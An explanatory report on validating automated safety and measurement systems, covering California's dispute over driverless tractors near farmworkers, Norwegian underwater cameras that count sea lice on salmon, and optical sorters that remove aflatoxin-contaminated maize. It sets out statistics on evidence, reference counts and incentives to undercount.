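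Cal/OSHA recommended denial. It considered the dataset too small to conclude that a driverless tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The board's staff wanted an advisory committee to discuss, among other things, a benchmark for detecting people in the tractor's path. ISO 18497 has no such benchmark.

The board denied the petition by four votes to three on 16 June 2022, Precision Farming Dealer reported. The board expected the data from Monarch's variance to show whether the rule needed changing.

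Two years later, the board was still waiting for data on how safe the tractors were around workers. Cal/OSHA reported in an August 2024 memo that the variance had produced none, because no workers had been in the fields.

In the same memo, Cal/OSHA dropped its general opposition to driverless machines and proposed starting with those under 500 lb, 20 horsepower and 2 mph. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the previous section, a machine at 2 mph stops within about 0.65 m, compared with 4.4 m at 12 km/h (7.5 mph). A light machine also does less damage if it fails to stop. But ordinary tractors weigh thousands of pounds, so the proposal would mainly help makers of small robots.

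The memo also confirmed that farms could use driverless machines of any size when no workers were in the danger zone. As Rice Farming explains, a place without employees is not a worksite under Cal/OSHA's jurisdiction. This suits the driverless orchard sprayers made by the Californian firm GUSS, because workers have to stay away from the chemicals anyway. One person in a pickup at the edge of the field monitors up to eight sprayers. But Bryan Little, who directs policy advocacy at the California Farm Bureau, said many other farm jobs need people nearby.

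### What hours without an injury can show

Suppose a company's tractors have worked for N hours without injuring anyone. If injuries occur at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / N ≈ 3/N

After 10,000 hours without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 3/10,000, or one injury in about 3,300 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the record rules out only rates above this bound. At the bound, a fleet of 100 tractors each working 1,000 hours a year would cause about 30 injuries a year.

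The two stages in Monarch's petition total 1,000 hours. If no one were injured in that time, the result would rule out only rates above one injury in about 330 hours. For half of those hours, an operator on the tractor could have prevented accidents. Ruling out rates above one injury in a million hours would require three million hours without an injury, which would take the fleet of 100 tractors 30 years.

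The bound also assumes that the tractors will meet people as often in future as they did during the trial. If people were near the tractors for only 1% of the 10,000 hours, the record contains 100 hours of exposure and rules out only rates above one injury per 33 hours near people. If nobody was ever near the tractors, as in Monarch's trial, the record sets no limit on that rate. Hours in empty fields can still show other things, such as whether a tractor stays inside its boundary.

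### Recording encounters as well as hours

John Shutske, who studies farm safety at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, presented *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* to an advisory committee that the board had set up. He argued that operating hours are only a start as evidence of safety. He wants manufacturers to record what their machines encounter over several seasons, how the safety functions respond, and the conditions at the time. The record should include both close calls and successes.

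Suppose two fleets have each worked 10,000 hours without an injury. The first worked in empty fields, while the second encountered people 2,000 times and failed to stop at a safe distance in 10 cases, eight of them at dusk. Both fleets have the same number of injuries per hour, but the second fleet's records also show that it failed in 0.5% of encounters and give a reason to keep it away from people at dusk until the manufacturer has fixed the problem. Close calls are also more common than injuries, so they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

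A tractor can log only the people it detects, so if its software misses someone altogether, the log will show no encounter. An observer or a continuous video recording that people review later could identify these missed encounters.

Manufacturers also need a reason to report close calls honestly. Monarch's plan would have blocked a company's progress after a single close call, giving companies a reason to leave it out of their records. A regulator that wants complete records has to accept some close calls and look at how often they happen and how serious they are.

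Shutske also suggests pooling anonymised records by job and type of sensor, such as lidar on tractors doing tillage. This would help small companies that have few operating hours of their own. But two tractors with the same lidar may run different software and miss people at different rates, so the pooled figure could hide a bad model.

Shutske would combine these records with design standards, functional safety and risk assessments in which engineers, dealers, service staff and operators try to foresee what could go wrong. He quotes Hernan Hernandez of the California Farmworker Foundation, who asked for more farmworkers to take part because they know the terrain and the work. Shutske also thinks companies should have to document the safety of small, slow machines instead of assuming it, which is relevant to Cal/OSHA's 500 lb proposal.

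### The advisory committee and its four options

In November 2024, the board ordered its staff to set up the committee, two and a half years after the staff had recommended one. The board's invitation, *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), lists planning how to collect data as one of the committee's goals. Growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators met three times in 2025, including once for a field demonstration in Salinas. In June, there was little consensus among them, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter (2025).

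At the first meeting, Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers said the industry needed data to update the law but had to collect it under the existing law, as Agri-Pulse reported. Although the rule makes it hard to test tractors around Californian farmworkers, manufacturers can stage encounters with dummies in an empty field and record real ones in other states. Agtonomy, a Californian company that makes driverless farm technology, already has machines working elsewhere, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*.

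The committee found almost no hard data on injuries involving driverless tractors, in California or abroad, mainly because accident reporting systems do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors. A lack of recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence that the machines are safe.

Agri-Pulse describes the four options in the staff report. The last column of the table considers what evidence each would be likely to produce.

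| Option | What it would involve | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, slow, low-powered machines could work near people | Encounters at low risk, but little about full-size tractors |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver or nearby observer during tests | Encounters, including people the software missed, if the observer records them |
| Approval before use | Cal/OSHA would review every machine, and companies would promptly report accidents and near misses | Failures, but not how many encounters went well |
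| No new rule | Companies would apply for variances one by one | Depends on the terms of each variance |

Supervised testing would probably produce the most useful evidence, because an observer can notice a person the tractor has failed to detect. It would also be slow. The staff based it loosely on California's staged permits for driverless cars, and AEM warned in *California Advocacy* (2025) that such a process could take nearly a decade, but did not explain the estimate.

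AEM also reported that on 20 November 2025 the board "declined to vote" on the committee's recommendation and told the committee to find a faster solution. This makes the meeting sound more decisive than it was. The *November 2025 Agenda* listed the item only as a committee update, and the board's chair, Joe Alioto, said at the meeting that the report was purely informational and promised more public input before any decision.

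### Arguments over changing the rule

Little calls the situation absurd because similar machines already work without a rider in California's parks and on its roadsides. This inconsistency alone doesn't show whether the farm rule is too strict or the other rules are too loose. He wants the board to allow machines that meet international safety standards. This would be quick, but each manufacturer would decide what miss rate is acceptable.

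Supporters also argue that driverless machines protect drivers from rollovers and pesticides. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, told the board that driverless sprayers keep people out of protective suits and away from possible exposure. Delaying their use therefore carries safety risks too. However, the 2024 memo already allows driverless spraying in empty fields. The remaining dispute is about work near other people, where removing the driver protects that person but may put people on foot at greater risk.

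Approving each machine could also overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Miiller predicted hundreds of applications from dozens of manufacturers, for systems that change every few years. Experience with variances supports his concern. Agtonomy applied for one in January 2025, and in November Monarch was still the only company that had been through the process. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said start-ups raise money on 18-month timelines and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit.

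Miiller instead proposes an interim period in which the machines work in fields while the state builds its own dataset. This would produce evidence of how they perform around real workers sooner than the other proposals would. But it would expose those workers to a risk that nobody has measured. It would be hard to justify without a record of encounters and a way to halt a model that performs badly.

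Rob Carrion, who represents Local 3 of the Operating Engineers union and sat on the committee, asked for more information on incidents and near misses. The dispute is also about jobs. Tim Bucher, a farmer and Agtonomy's chief executive, said he had seen no reduction in human labour in states where farms use the company's technology, and that growers of high-value crops cannot find enough workers. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and a shortage of workers today does not guarantee that drivers will keep their jobs.

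Cal/OSHA's strongest argument is that farmworkers cannot choose which tractor works beside them, so those who want to use a driverless tractor should bear the burden of proof. But Cal/OSHA compared driverless tractors with human operators in 2022, and that comparison also requires injury rates for tractors with drivers.

### Monarch's closure and the lawsuit

Monarch, whose variance was supposed to provide the missing data, was collapsing by the time the board met in November 2025. Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealership, had sued Monarch that September over ten tractors it bought for nearly $800,000. According to Farm Equipment, Burks alleges that Monarch wrongly led it to believe the machines could drive themselves anywhere and at any hour. The dealership also claims that Monarch tried and failed to make them work autonomously, eventually admitted their limitations and refused to take them back.

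Monarch denied the allegations in a court filing, according to *Monarch Tractor sued over tractors that were ‘unable to operate autonomously’*, a TechCrunch report. The case has moved from state to federal court, which does not appear to have ruled on the claims.

On 19 November 2025, the day before the board's meeting, Monarch warned 102 employees of layoffs and told them it planned to license its software to other manufacturers. It laid off nearly all its staff that autumn and left its headquarters early in 2026, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2026). In April, Monarch announced that a large equipment manufacturer had acquired its core technology, including the software that detects obstacles. Precision Farming Dealer (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the buyer was Caterpillar.

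The collapse also hurt dealers who had stocked the tractors. In *When Innovation Becomes a Liability*, a column for equipment dealers, Davis (2026) questioned whether manufacturers would meet their obligations to buy back machines.

Burks's claims are about whether the tractors could drive themselves, not whether they endangered anyone. If they are true, they would also cast doubt on how much of Monarch's experience in California involved tractors working without human help. Monarch closed before the variance was due to end in August 2026. California had relied on this one start-up for its data, and a trial that included several companies would have been less vulnerable to the failure of one.

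### The failed compromise of 2026

The advisory committee did not resume work quickly after the November meeting. In May 2026, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* listed its last meeting as August 2025 and gave no date for the next. AEM had launched a campaign aimed at Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025 (AEM, 2025). By February 2026, farm groups and manufacturers were lobbying legislative leaders as well as Newsom, according to California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026).

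California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026) describes a compromise between farm employers and legislative leaders that would have allowed driverless farm machines throughout the state. Users would have had to report how they used the machines, any injuries or incidents, and any workers displaced. But the Legislature left the compromise out of AB 187, the employment bill it passed on 31 August 2026. The Farm Bureau, which is on one side of the dispute, says opposition from organised labour appears to have doomed the compromise.

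The reporting requirement would have improved on the present lack of data. If the reports on use included operating hours, the state could have calculated an injury rate and its upper bound. To learn how reliably the tractors detect people, it would also have needed a count of their encounters with people, including those that ended safely.

The operator rule remains in force. Shannon Douglass, the Farm Bureau's president, says California is the only state where farmers cannot use the technology, although the 2024 memo lets them use it in empty fields. She expects changing the rule to be one of the organisation's highest priorities in 2027, Shipp reported in *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends*.

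## Counting sea lice on farmed salmon in Norway

Every salmon farm in Norway reports a count of parasitic lice to the food safety authority, Mattilsynet, normally every week. Farm workers usually count the lice by hand on a few fish from each cage, and the counts are imprecise. Underwater cameras can examine far more fish without touching them, and in 2024 about 30 companies received permission to report camera counts instead. It is hard to show that a camera counts correctly, because the hand count used to check it is uncertain and tends to be too low.

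### Why the count matters

The salmon louse is a small crustacean that feeds on the skin and blood of salmon. Its larvae drift from farm to farm and infect wild salmon and sea trout. Norwegian law therefore limits the average number of adult female lice per farmed fish. The limit is 0.5 for most of the year and 0.2 in spring, when young wild salmon swim out to sea. A farm that reaches the limit has to act, usually by delousing its fish.

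Mattilsynet's *Veiledning om kravene til søknader om å bruke nye metoder* (2020), guidance for farms that want to count lice in new ways, lists other uses of the counts. Inspectors use them to choose which farms to visit, and Mattilsynet can use them to order a farm to cut production temporarily. Researchers use them to estimate the risk to wild fish. The counts are also used in the models behind the "traffic light" system, which determines every second year whether farms in each stretch of coast may grow.

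### Counting by hand

The rules require farms to check at least 20 randomly chosen fish from every cage in spring and at least 10 during the rest of the year. The spring period is weeks 14 to 21 in most of the country and weeks 19 to 26 in the three northernmost counties. Workers net the fish, anaesthetise them and examine them one at a time. They record adult females, other mobile lice and sessile lice, which are young lice still fixed to the skin. They also count lice that drop off in the anaesthetic bath. The farm then reports the average of its cage averages.

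Bui, Folkedal and colleagues (2024) report in *Standardisation of manual louse counts for validation of automatic camera systems* that farmers are reluctant to sample more than the minimum because crowding and handling stress the fish. Crowding also dislodges lice before anyone can count them. In preliminary data they cite from four trials, fish crowded for one to two hours lost an average of 8% of their adult female lice and 20% of their youngest mobile lice. These lice come off in the net, so checking the bath does not recover them.

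The way workers catch the fish can also bias the count upwards. Salmon that jumped into one experimental trap carried three times as many lice as other fish.

Farms also have a reason to prefer a low lice count. Mattilsynet's *Tenke nytt om lus*, a presentation on reforming the rules, lists incentives for "strategic counting" among the problems with manual counts. For example, a farm could choose a favourable day for counting or repeat a high count. The presentation does not say how often farms do this.

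### What 20 fish can show

Suppose the salmon in a cage carry a true average of 0.2 adult females, exactly the spring limit. Twenty fish would then carry four on average. If lice settled on fish at random, the number found would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of finding k lice when λ are expected is

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 4, workers would find exactly four lice 20% of the time and two or fewer 24% of the time. Conversely, a count of four is compatible with a true mean from about 0.05 to 0.5 lice per fish. At the lower end of that range, only about one sample in 40 would contain four or more lice, and at the upper end, only about one in 40 would contain four or fewer.

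| Sample | Adult females found | Estimate per fish | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fish (one cage, most of the year) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.16–1.17 |
| 20 fish (one cage, spring) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05–0.51 |
| 30 fish (one cage) | 6 | 0.2 | 0.07–0.44 |
| 160 fish (eight cages, spring) | 32 | 0.2 | 0.14–0.28 |

The real intervals are wider because lice cluster, with many on a few fish and none on most. Biologists often model this by giving the count per fish a variance of m + m²/k, where m is the mean and a smaller k means more clustering. For a mean of 0.2 and an illustrative k of 0.5, the random error is 18% larger than under the Poisson distribution.

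Averaging over cages helps a farm estimate its overall level, which the legal limit applies to. But even with eight cages and no clustering, a farm with a true mean of 0.15 would count 0.2 or more about 7% of the time, and a farm with a true mean of 0.25 would count less than 0.2 about 9% of the time. If the second farm counted twice and reported the lower figure, its chance of appearing under the limit would rise to 16%.

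Bui and colleagues found that, on a commercial farm, the standard error of a cage's average lice count was 36% of the mean with 10 fish, 27% with 20 and 22% with 30. These errors are smaller than expected from the table because the fish had more lice. Even without clustering, a sample of 20 fish must carry about 14 lice in total for the standard error to be 27%. With four lice in total, it would be 50%.

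A camera can reduce this random error. Suppose it photographs one side of 5,000 different salmon with a true mean of 0.2 adult female lice per fish. About 500 lice would be visible, and doubling that count to allow for the hidden side gives a mean of 0.2, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.22. But if the software detects only 80% of the visible lice and raises no false alarms, the estimate falls to about 0.16, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.18. More photographs would narrow this interval without correcting the undercount.

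### How an underwater camera counts lice

The system that Bui and colleagues tested comes from the Norwegian company OptoScale. It has a pair of cameras for measuring distance, a high-resolution colour camera for finding lice and two lamps. The software works in several steps:

1. A trained model finds each fish in the image and crops the picture around it.
2. The paired cameras measure the distance to the fish, and the software rejects fish that are out of focus or poorly visible.
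3. A second model marks each louse as an adult female salmon louse, another mobile salmon louse or *Caligus elongatus*, a different species that also lives on salmon.
4. The software traces the outline of the fish and discards any louse outside it, which is probably on another fish.
5. It counts a louse on the outline once, because a camera on the other side might also see it. A louse well inside the outline counts twice, to allow for the side that the camera cannot see.

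If 1,000 pictures of fish show 90 adult female lice inside the fish's outline and 20 on it, the estimate is (2 × 90 + 20) / 1,000, or 0.2 per fish. This assumes that lice are equally common on both sides of a salmon.

Missed lice and false detections partly cancel out in a count. The number of lice reported equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so a system with 80% recall and 80% precision gets the total right even though a fifth of its detections are wrong. The errors may no longer cancel out to the same degree when conditions change. For example, if the software mistakes a fixed number of spots and scars for lice on every thousand fish, those false detections will make up a larger share of the count when real lice are scarce.

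Cameras of this kind are unlikely to count sessile lice accurately. The legal limit does not cover sessile lice, but they give early warning of an outbreak. The software can also confuse *Caligus* with mobile salmon lice, and it may miss some lice where they sit close together. A badly placed camera may record too few fish, or unrepresentative ones, so farms need to keep it level with the main school. A useful routine check is to compare the sizes of the fish on camera with those of fish caught by hand, since a large difference would suggest that at least one sample is unrepresentative.

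### The 2024 comparison

Bui and colleagues compared camera counts with two kinds of hand count. Two of the four authors worked at Norway's Institute of Marine Research, and a third worked at OptoScale, which provided all the camera counts. The first trial ran from August to November 2023 in four small research cages, each with about 3,000 salmon. The second used four full-size cages on a nearby commercial farm, with camera counts from December 2023 until late summer 2024.

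Trained staff from the institute made careful "standardised" counts of lice on 100 fish per cage in the first trial. In the second, they checked 60 fish per cage, and later about 30. On the commercial farm, the workers also made their usual weekly counts on 10 to 20 fish. The comparison covered zero to seven adult female lice per fish.

The researchers measured agreement with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step. They also fitted a straight line to predict the camera count from each hand count. The last three rows of the table use their equations for adult females.

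| | Compared with standardised counts | Compared with the farm's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, adult females | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Correlation, other mobile salmon lice | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Correlation, *Caligus* | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Camera count when the hand count is 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Camera count when the hand count is 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Camera count when the hand count is 2 | 1.61 | 2.88 |

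The camera's counts agreed much better with the standardised counts than with the farm's own, partly because the standardised counts used more fish and so had less random error. But the farm's counts were nearly always lower than the standardised ones, which random error alone would not explain.

A high correlation does not show that a camera counts correctly, because a camera that always reported half the true number would have a correlation of 1. Bui and colleagues suggest correlation as a simple way to evaluate a system and consider a value above 0.80 achievable. A regulator would also need to check how large the difference between the counts is near the legal limits. The fitted line is a weak guide there because cages with several lice per fish strongly influence it.

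If the line holds at low levels, the camera's count is 40% higher than a careful count at the spring limit. Bui and colleagues point out that free-swimming fish should carry more lice than fish that have been through a net. That could explain a higher camera count at low levels, but false alarms could also contribute, and the comparison cannot separate the two. When infestations were heavy, though, the camera counted fewer lice than the staff, which may be because it missed lice in clusters.

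The trials clearly showed domain shift. OptoScale ran two versions of its detector, one built for clear water and one for murky water. When visibility in the research cages fell below 6 m, the clear-water version found only about one in five mobile lice. It also undercounted on the commercial farm in spring, when algae clouded the water and the limit dropped to 0.2. A detector tested only in winter could therefore be approved and then fail in spring, when the lower limit makes accuracy most important.

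The table gives the correlations for the murky-water version, which did well throughout. Both sites were in one municipality and used one supplier's cameras, so the results provide little evidence about other suppliers' systems or other parts of the coast.

### Making the hand count more reliable

Before this project, every farm allowed to report camera counts had obtained permission by showing that those counts agreed with manual counts from the same cages. If a cage truly has 0.25 adult female lice per fish and the workers find 80% of them, they report 0.2, and a perfect camera would appear to overcount by 25%. Its supplier could remove the apparent error by scaling the results down, but the camera would then reproduce the workers' undercount in every cage where it was used.

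The camera is scored against the hand count, which is the reference standard. The Norwegian Veterinary Institute's *Telling av lakselus* (2018) explains that properly measuring the error of a count would require knowing a farm's true average, which is not realistic. The best available option is to make the hand count more thorough and measure how much it varies.

The institute's procedure, known as AutoSOP, does this with cheap equipment. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Veileder for manuell lusetelling (AutoSOP)* tells a trained counter to:

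- handle the fish gently and avoid crowding them tightly
- examine 30 fish from each cage
- lay each fish in a shallow, light-coloured tub of clean seawater and search it with a headlamp, lifting the fins with tweezers
- move lice onto white paper when their stage or species is unclear, or when there are too many to keep track of
- pour the anaesthetic bath through a fine sieve and count the lice left behind

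This takes about a minute per fish instead of half a minute. Counting under water helps because the wet skin causes no reflections there. When experienced staff counted the same fish both ways, they found only half as many small mobile lice in air as in water, according to Havforskningsinstituttet's *Referansemetode for manuell lusetelling (AutoSOP)*. They found 93% as many adult females, the stage the law limits, so counting in air explains little of the gap between the farm's counts and the standardised ones for that stage. Other causes may include less thorough searching and lice left in the bath.

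The procedure cannot recover lice lost in the net, and no one knows exactly how much its results vary between counters, catching methods and times of day. A follow-up project, LuseMet, is meant to measure this variation. It runs from January 2026 to March 2027 and also examines how the number of fish, their size and the presence of *Caligus* affect the result. Counters record the weather, visibility and degree of crowding. The institute collects camera data for the preceding five days directly from the suppliers, which makes it harder for a farm or supplier to choose which camera results are compared.

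Under the instructions, counts should preferably be done in cages with more than about 0.2 adult females per fish, or with many other lice, so that there are enough lice to measure. This makes statistical sense, but much of the evidence will then come from lice levels above the spring limit. To check a camera at 0.1 or 0.2 adult females per fish, researchers would need to count many more fish or combine results from many cages.

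### Permission for individual farms

Mattilsynet, the Norwegian Food Safety Authority, has been able to exempt farms from manual counting since 2020. Under its guidance, the farm is responsible for the application, and permission covers named sites and cages for a limited period. The supplier must test the system on commercial farms alongside manual counts, and independent experts must assess the evidence. The farm must then keep checking that the camera works at least as well as the legally required count.

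These conditions cover both validation and routine checks, but outsiders cannot easily judge how well farms have met them. According to Bui and colleagues, successful applicants have not shared their validation methods. Smaller companies may also lack the resources to design their own validation study.

*Status automatisk lusetelling*, a presentation by two Mattilsynet officials (Djupevåg and Rokkones, 2025), reports that the roughly 30 companies that received an exemption in 2024 used seven systems between them. Suppliers had to take part in research that the authorities initiated, and their systems had to show both the original count and the adjusted one. Manual counts made under supervision could override the camera's.

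The officials stressed that Norway had not approved any method and that some systems in use did not count well enough. They based this assessment on research, inspections and counts made when farms deloused their fish, but did not publish error rates or name the systems, so farmers cannot tell from this which cameras are inadequate.

For 2025 the officials proposed keeping the requirement to take part in research, which in practice meant joining the institute's project on manual counts. Exemptions would then serve mainly to collect evidence until permanent rules were ready.

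### Testing automatic reporting

Mattilsynet (2026) describes a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which companies and a regulator test new technology together. For six weeks in late 2025, Mattilsynet worked with OptoScale and the certification company DNV on a system that sends lice counts directly from the suppliers' computers to Mattilsynet.

The team considered collecting images and a continuous stream of data but decided that one daily average per cage was enough. Each report would also include the sea temperature, the camera model, the version of the counting software and a measure of uncertainty. The software version matters because an update can change the count even when the number of lice has not changed.

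Daily reporting also makes strategic counting harder, because farms that had to report only one day a week could choose the day with the lowest camera count. But the prototype lets the sender correct or delete a report, so Mattilsynet would need a record of changes to be sure that nobody had altered the figures afterwards.

The transfer worked technically, but farmers would only let the participants share their data with Mattilsynet if the names of farms and companies were hidden. The team had to replay old, anonymised data instead of receiving live counts. The trial therefore showed that Mattilsynet's computers can receive the numbers, but not how the system would handle broken cameras and missing days on working farms. It was not designed to test whether the counts were correct.

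Mattilsynet also reported that automatic counts are usually higher than manual ones and not directly comparable. The project team still judged that several suppliers now provide better and more comparable figures than manual counting does. This is consistent with the officials' warning two months earlier, since the market can include several good systems and some poor ones.

### The planned standard and certification

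A committee at Standard Norge, the national standards body, is writing a standard for counting lice without handling the fish. The standard could set common requirements for suppliers' equipment and for how they report uncertainty. But the committee has removed validation from the standard, according to Djupevåg and Rokkones. A supplier could therefore meet the standard without showing that its camera counts accurately.

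Mattilsynet plans to put the validation requirements in a regulation instead. Under its proposal, an accredited certification body would check each system against the regulation and the standard, and a third party would follow up to confirm that it still worked. Farms would then no longer each have to prove that the same camera model works. They would still need local checks, since a certified camera can hang at the wrong depth or have a dirty window.

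Certification depends on an agreed test, which in turn depends on a hand count with known uncertainty, but LuseMet will not finish until March 2027. The officials had aimed to complete the standard earlier, in the first half of 2026, after a public consultation. It was still a draft in February, and Standard Norge does not appear to have published it since. The certification scheme also remains a proposal.

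### What a wrong count costs, and who pays

A count that is too high can make a farm delouse fish that did not need it. The farm pays for the treatment, and the extra crowding and handling can injure the salmon. Random counting error also leads to extra treatments. In *Effekter av ulike strategier for bekjempelse av lakselus*, Norsk Regnesentral, a Norwegian research institute for statistics and computing, modelled different ways of controlling lice. In the model, counting 20 fish per cage instead of 10 reduced treatments by about 10% when farms treated cages individually and about 5% when they treated all cages together. More precise counts can therefore save farms money even if they are no lower on average.

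A count that is too low saves the farm a treatment in the short term, but the lice keep breeding and the farm may face a larger outbreak later. Much of the harm falls on wild fish and on neighbouring farms, which have no say in how the farm counts. *Høringsinnspill* (2026), a response to a government consultation from researchers at Universitetet i Bergen, Veterinærinstituttet and NTNU Samfunnsforskning, describes lice as a shared risk that can create collective action problems. Each farm benefits if its neighbours count honestly and treat early, but bears the cost of its own treatments.

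During the transition to camera counting, a farm that switches to an accurate camera may report more lice than a neighbour that still counts by hand, and so have to treat sooner even if both have the same number. Some farmers told the researchers or Mattilsynet that they feared this. Farms also have a financial reason to choose a system that undercounts over a more accurate one. Validating all systems in the same way would remove much of that advantage, and a fixed date for all farms to switch would help early adopters.

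Bias matters even more for national decisions, because random errors largely average out over hundreds of cages but a shared undercount does not. A government white paper in 2025 proposed a lice quota, which would limit the total number of lice that farms release. Havforskningsinstituttet's *Lusekvote* (2026) recommends basing limits on adult females instead of larvae, because adult females are easier to count and the limits would be easier to enforce. It estimates that the acceptable total for protecting wild salmon is roughly 0.9 to 4 million adult females at any time, depending on the stretch of coast. For sea trout, which stay near the farms longer, the range is about 0.08 to 1.25 million.

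The total number of adult female lice is the average per fish multiplied by the number of fish. Ten million salmon with a reported average of 0.2 would carry 2 million, but if the counts missed a fifth of the lice, there would actually be 2.5 million. Enforcing a quota would also require accurate fish numbers for each cage, which Mattilsynet does not receive daily, so better cameras alone would not be enough.

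## Sorting food and finding foreign objects on the production line

An optical sorter scores each item separately and removes suspect ones within milliseconds, whereas a lice camera reports one average for a whole cage of salmon. Mills and packhouses have long used optical sorters to remove discoloured grain, nuts and beans. Food companies also use them to remove maize and nuts contaminated with aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, and foreign objects such as bits of plastic in meat. Both hazards are rare, so most of what a sensitive sorter rejects is good food, which gives the company a reason to reduce its sensitivity.

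### From the feeder to the air jet

Pearson, Wicklow and Pasikatan (2004), in *Reduction of Aflatoxin and Fumonisin Contamination in Yellow Corn*, tested a commercial maize sorter that works in four steps:

1. A vibrating feeder shakes the maize into ten sloping channels, which line the kernels up in single file.
2. Each kernel falls between a front and a rear sensor, which measure how much light it reflects at two wavelengths, 750 and 1,200 nanometres. Both lie just beyond the red light that people can see.
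3. The machine combines the two readings into one signal and compares it with a threshold.
4. If the signal from either side exceeds the threshold, a puff of compressed air knocks the kernel into a reject bin.

Each channel handled 30 kg an hour, or about 25 kernels a second. Industrial sorters can process 15 tonnes an hour, or roughly 12,500 kernels a second across the whole machine. If a kernel falls at 3 metres a second and the air jet sits 6 cm below the sensors, the machine has 20 milliseconds to classify it. At that speed, a kernel 1 cm long passes the jet in about 3 milliseconds, so a slightly late puff can miss a bad kernel or remove a good one behind it.

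Larger products usually travel on a belt under a camera. A colour camera records three broad bands of light, while a hyperspectral camera records a hundred or more narrow bands, many of them in the infrared, giving a spectrum for every pixel. Two materials that look the same to the eye often have different spectra.

Fruit rolls as it moves along the line, so a camera can photograph each piece several times. Park, Pal and Mok (2026), in *A Two-Stage Detection—Tracking Framework for Stable Apple Quality Inspection*, propose tracking each apple from frame to frame and combining the results from each frame by vote to decide whether it is defective. The idea is sensible, but they tried it on YouTube videos with no labelled defects, and their results section describes what they expect to find. The paper therefore provides no evidence of how often such a sorter errs.

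### Why a few kernels carry most of the aflatoxin

Aflatoxin causes liver cancer, and large doses can kill quickly. *Multi-spectral kernel sorting to reduce aflatoxins and fumonisins in Kenyan maize* (Stasiewicz, Falade and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2004 outbreak in which 125 Kenyans died. Kenya's aflatoxin limit is 10 parts per billion (ppb), and the American limit for maize in human food is 20 ppb.

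The mould infects kernels one at a time, often through insect damage. Badly contaminated kernels often sit next to clean ones (Chavez, Cheng and Stasiewicz, 2020, *A Review of the Methodology of Analyzing Aflatoxin and Fumonisin*). *When to use one-dimensional, two-dimensional, and Shifted Transversal Design pooling* describes a sample of 432 kernels in which only six had 20 ppb or more. Those six had a median of 40,000 ppb, compared with 0.74 ppb among uncontaminated kernels.

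If one kernel in 2,000 of equal weight contains 40,000 ppb, the average is 20 ppb even when all the others are clean. Removing that kernel would make the maize safe while discarding only 0.05% of the grain. Condemning the whole lot would waste the other 1,999 kernels, which matters most where food is short. Stasiewicz and colleagues report that Kenya condemned 2.3 million bags of maize in 2010, and that much of it may have returned to the market illegally.

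The same unevenness makes contaminated lots hard to identify by testing. If one kernel in 2,000 is bad, a 500 g sample (about 1,500 kernels) has a 47% chance of containing no bad kernels. A laboratory testing such a sample would pass the lot, which is at the legal limit. Another sample from the same lot might contain two bad kernels, and the laboratory would then fail the lot.

Sorters detect signs of mould because aflatoxin itself has too little effect on reflected light to be detected directly. These signs include discolouration and chemical changes as the fungus breaks down the kernel's oils. A sorter may therefore reject a mouldy kernel that has no aflatoxin and pass a contaminated one that looks healthy. In the Kenyan study, 4 of 92 kernels above 10 ppb had none of the outward signs that the researchers checked for, such as insect damage or a glow under ultraviolet light.

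Pearson and colleagues first measured stationary kernels in a laboratory. Using two wavelengths, they identified 97% of kernels above 100 ppb, but only 30% of those with smaller detectable amounts. The working sorter identified roughly 80–90% of the heavily contaminated kernels, partly because some kernels passed the sensors at awkward angles. Chavez and colleagues found only two studies that had developed their classifiers on moving kernels, so most published accuracy figures probably overstate how well the machines work in use.

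### Toxin levels before and after sorting

The first five rows of the table come from Pearson and colleagues, who ran the sorter at a lenient setting meant to reject about 5% of the grain and a strict one meant to reject about 10%. The last row comes from *Aflatoxin Reduction in Maize by Industrial-Scale Cleaning Solutions* (Pascale, Logrieco and colleagues, 2020) and covers a whole cleaning line with sieves and air suction as well as an optical sorter.

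| Maize | Aflatoxin before (ppb) | Aflatoxin after (ppb) | Grain rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, natural infection, lenient | 49 | 13 | 5% |
| Kansas, natural infection, strict | 53 | 12 | 13% |
| Illinois, deliberately infected, lenient | 1,301 | 330 | 6% |
| Illinois, deliberately infected, strict | 1,235 | 155 | 13% |
| Illinois, almost clean, lenient | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1% |
| Italy, four 15-tonne batches | 25–64 | 5–14 | 6–7% |

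At the lenient setting, the sorter rejected 5% of the Kansas maize, and that 5% contained about three-quarters of the aflatoxin. The strict setting rejected more than twice as much grain without significantly reducing the aflatoxin further, so the extra rejects were probably mostly good kernels. On the deliberately infected maize, the strict setting removed more toxin than the lenient one, but the accepted grain still had nearly eight times the legal limit. A sorter that removes 80% of the aflatoxin can bring a batch below 20 ppb only if the batch starts below 100 ppb.

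The Italian batches came from the 2013 season, when aflatoxin levels were so high that a grain seller had maize fit only for biofuel. All four batches exceeded the EU limit for pig and poultry feed, which is 20 ppb of aflatoxin B1, the most common form of the toxin. Cleaning brought them below the limit, so the seller could return the maize to the feed market.

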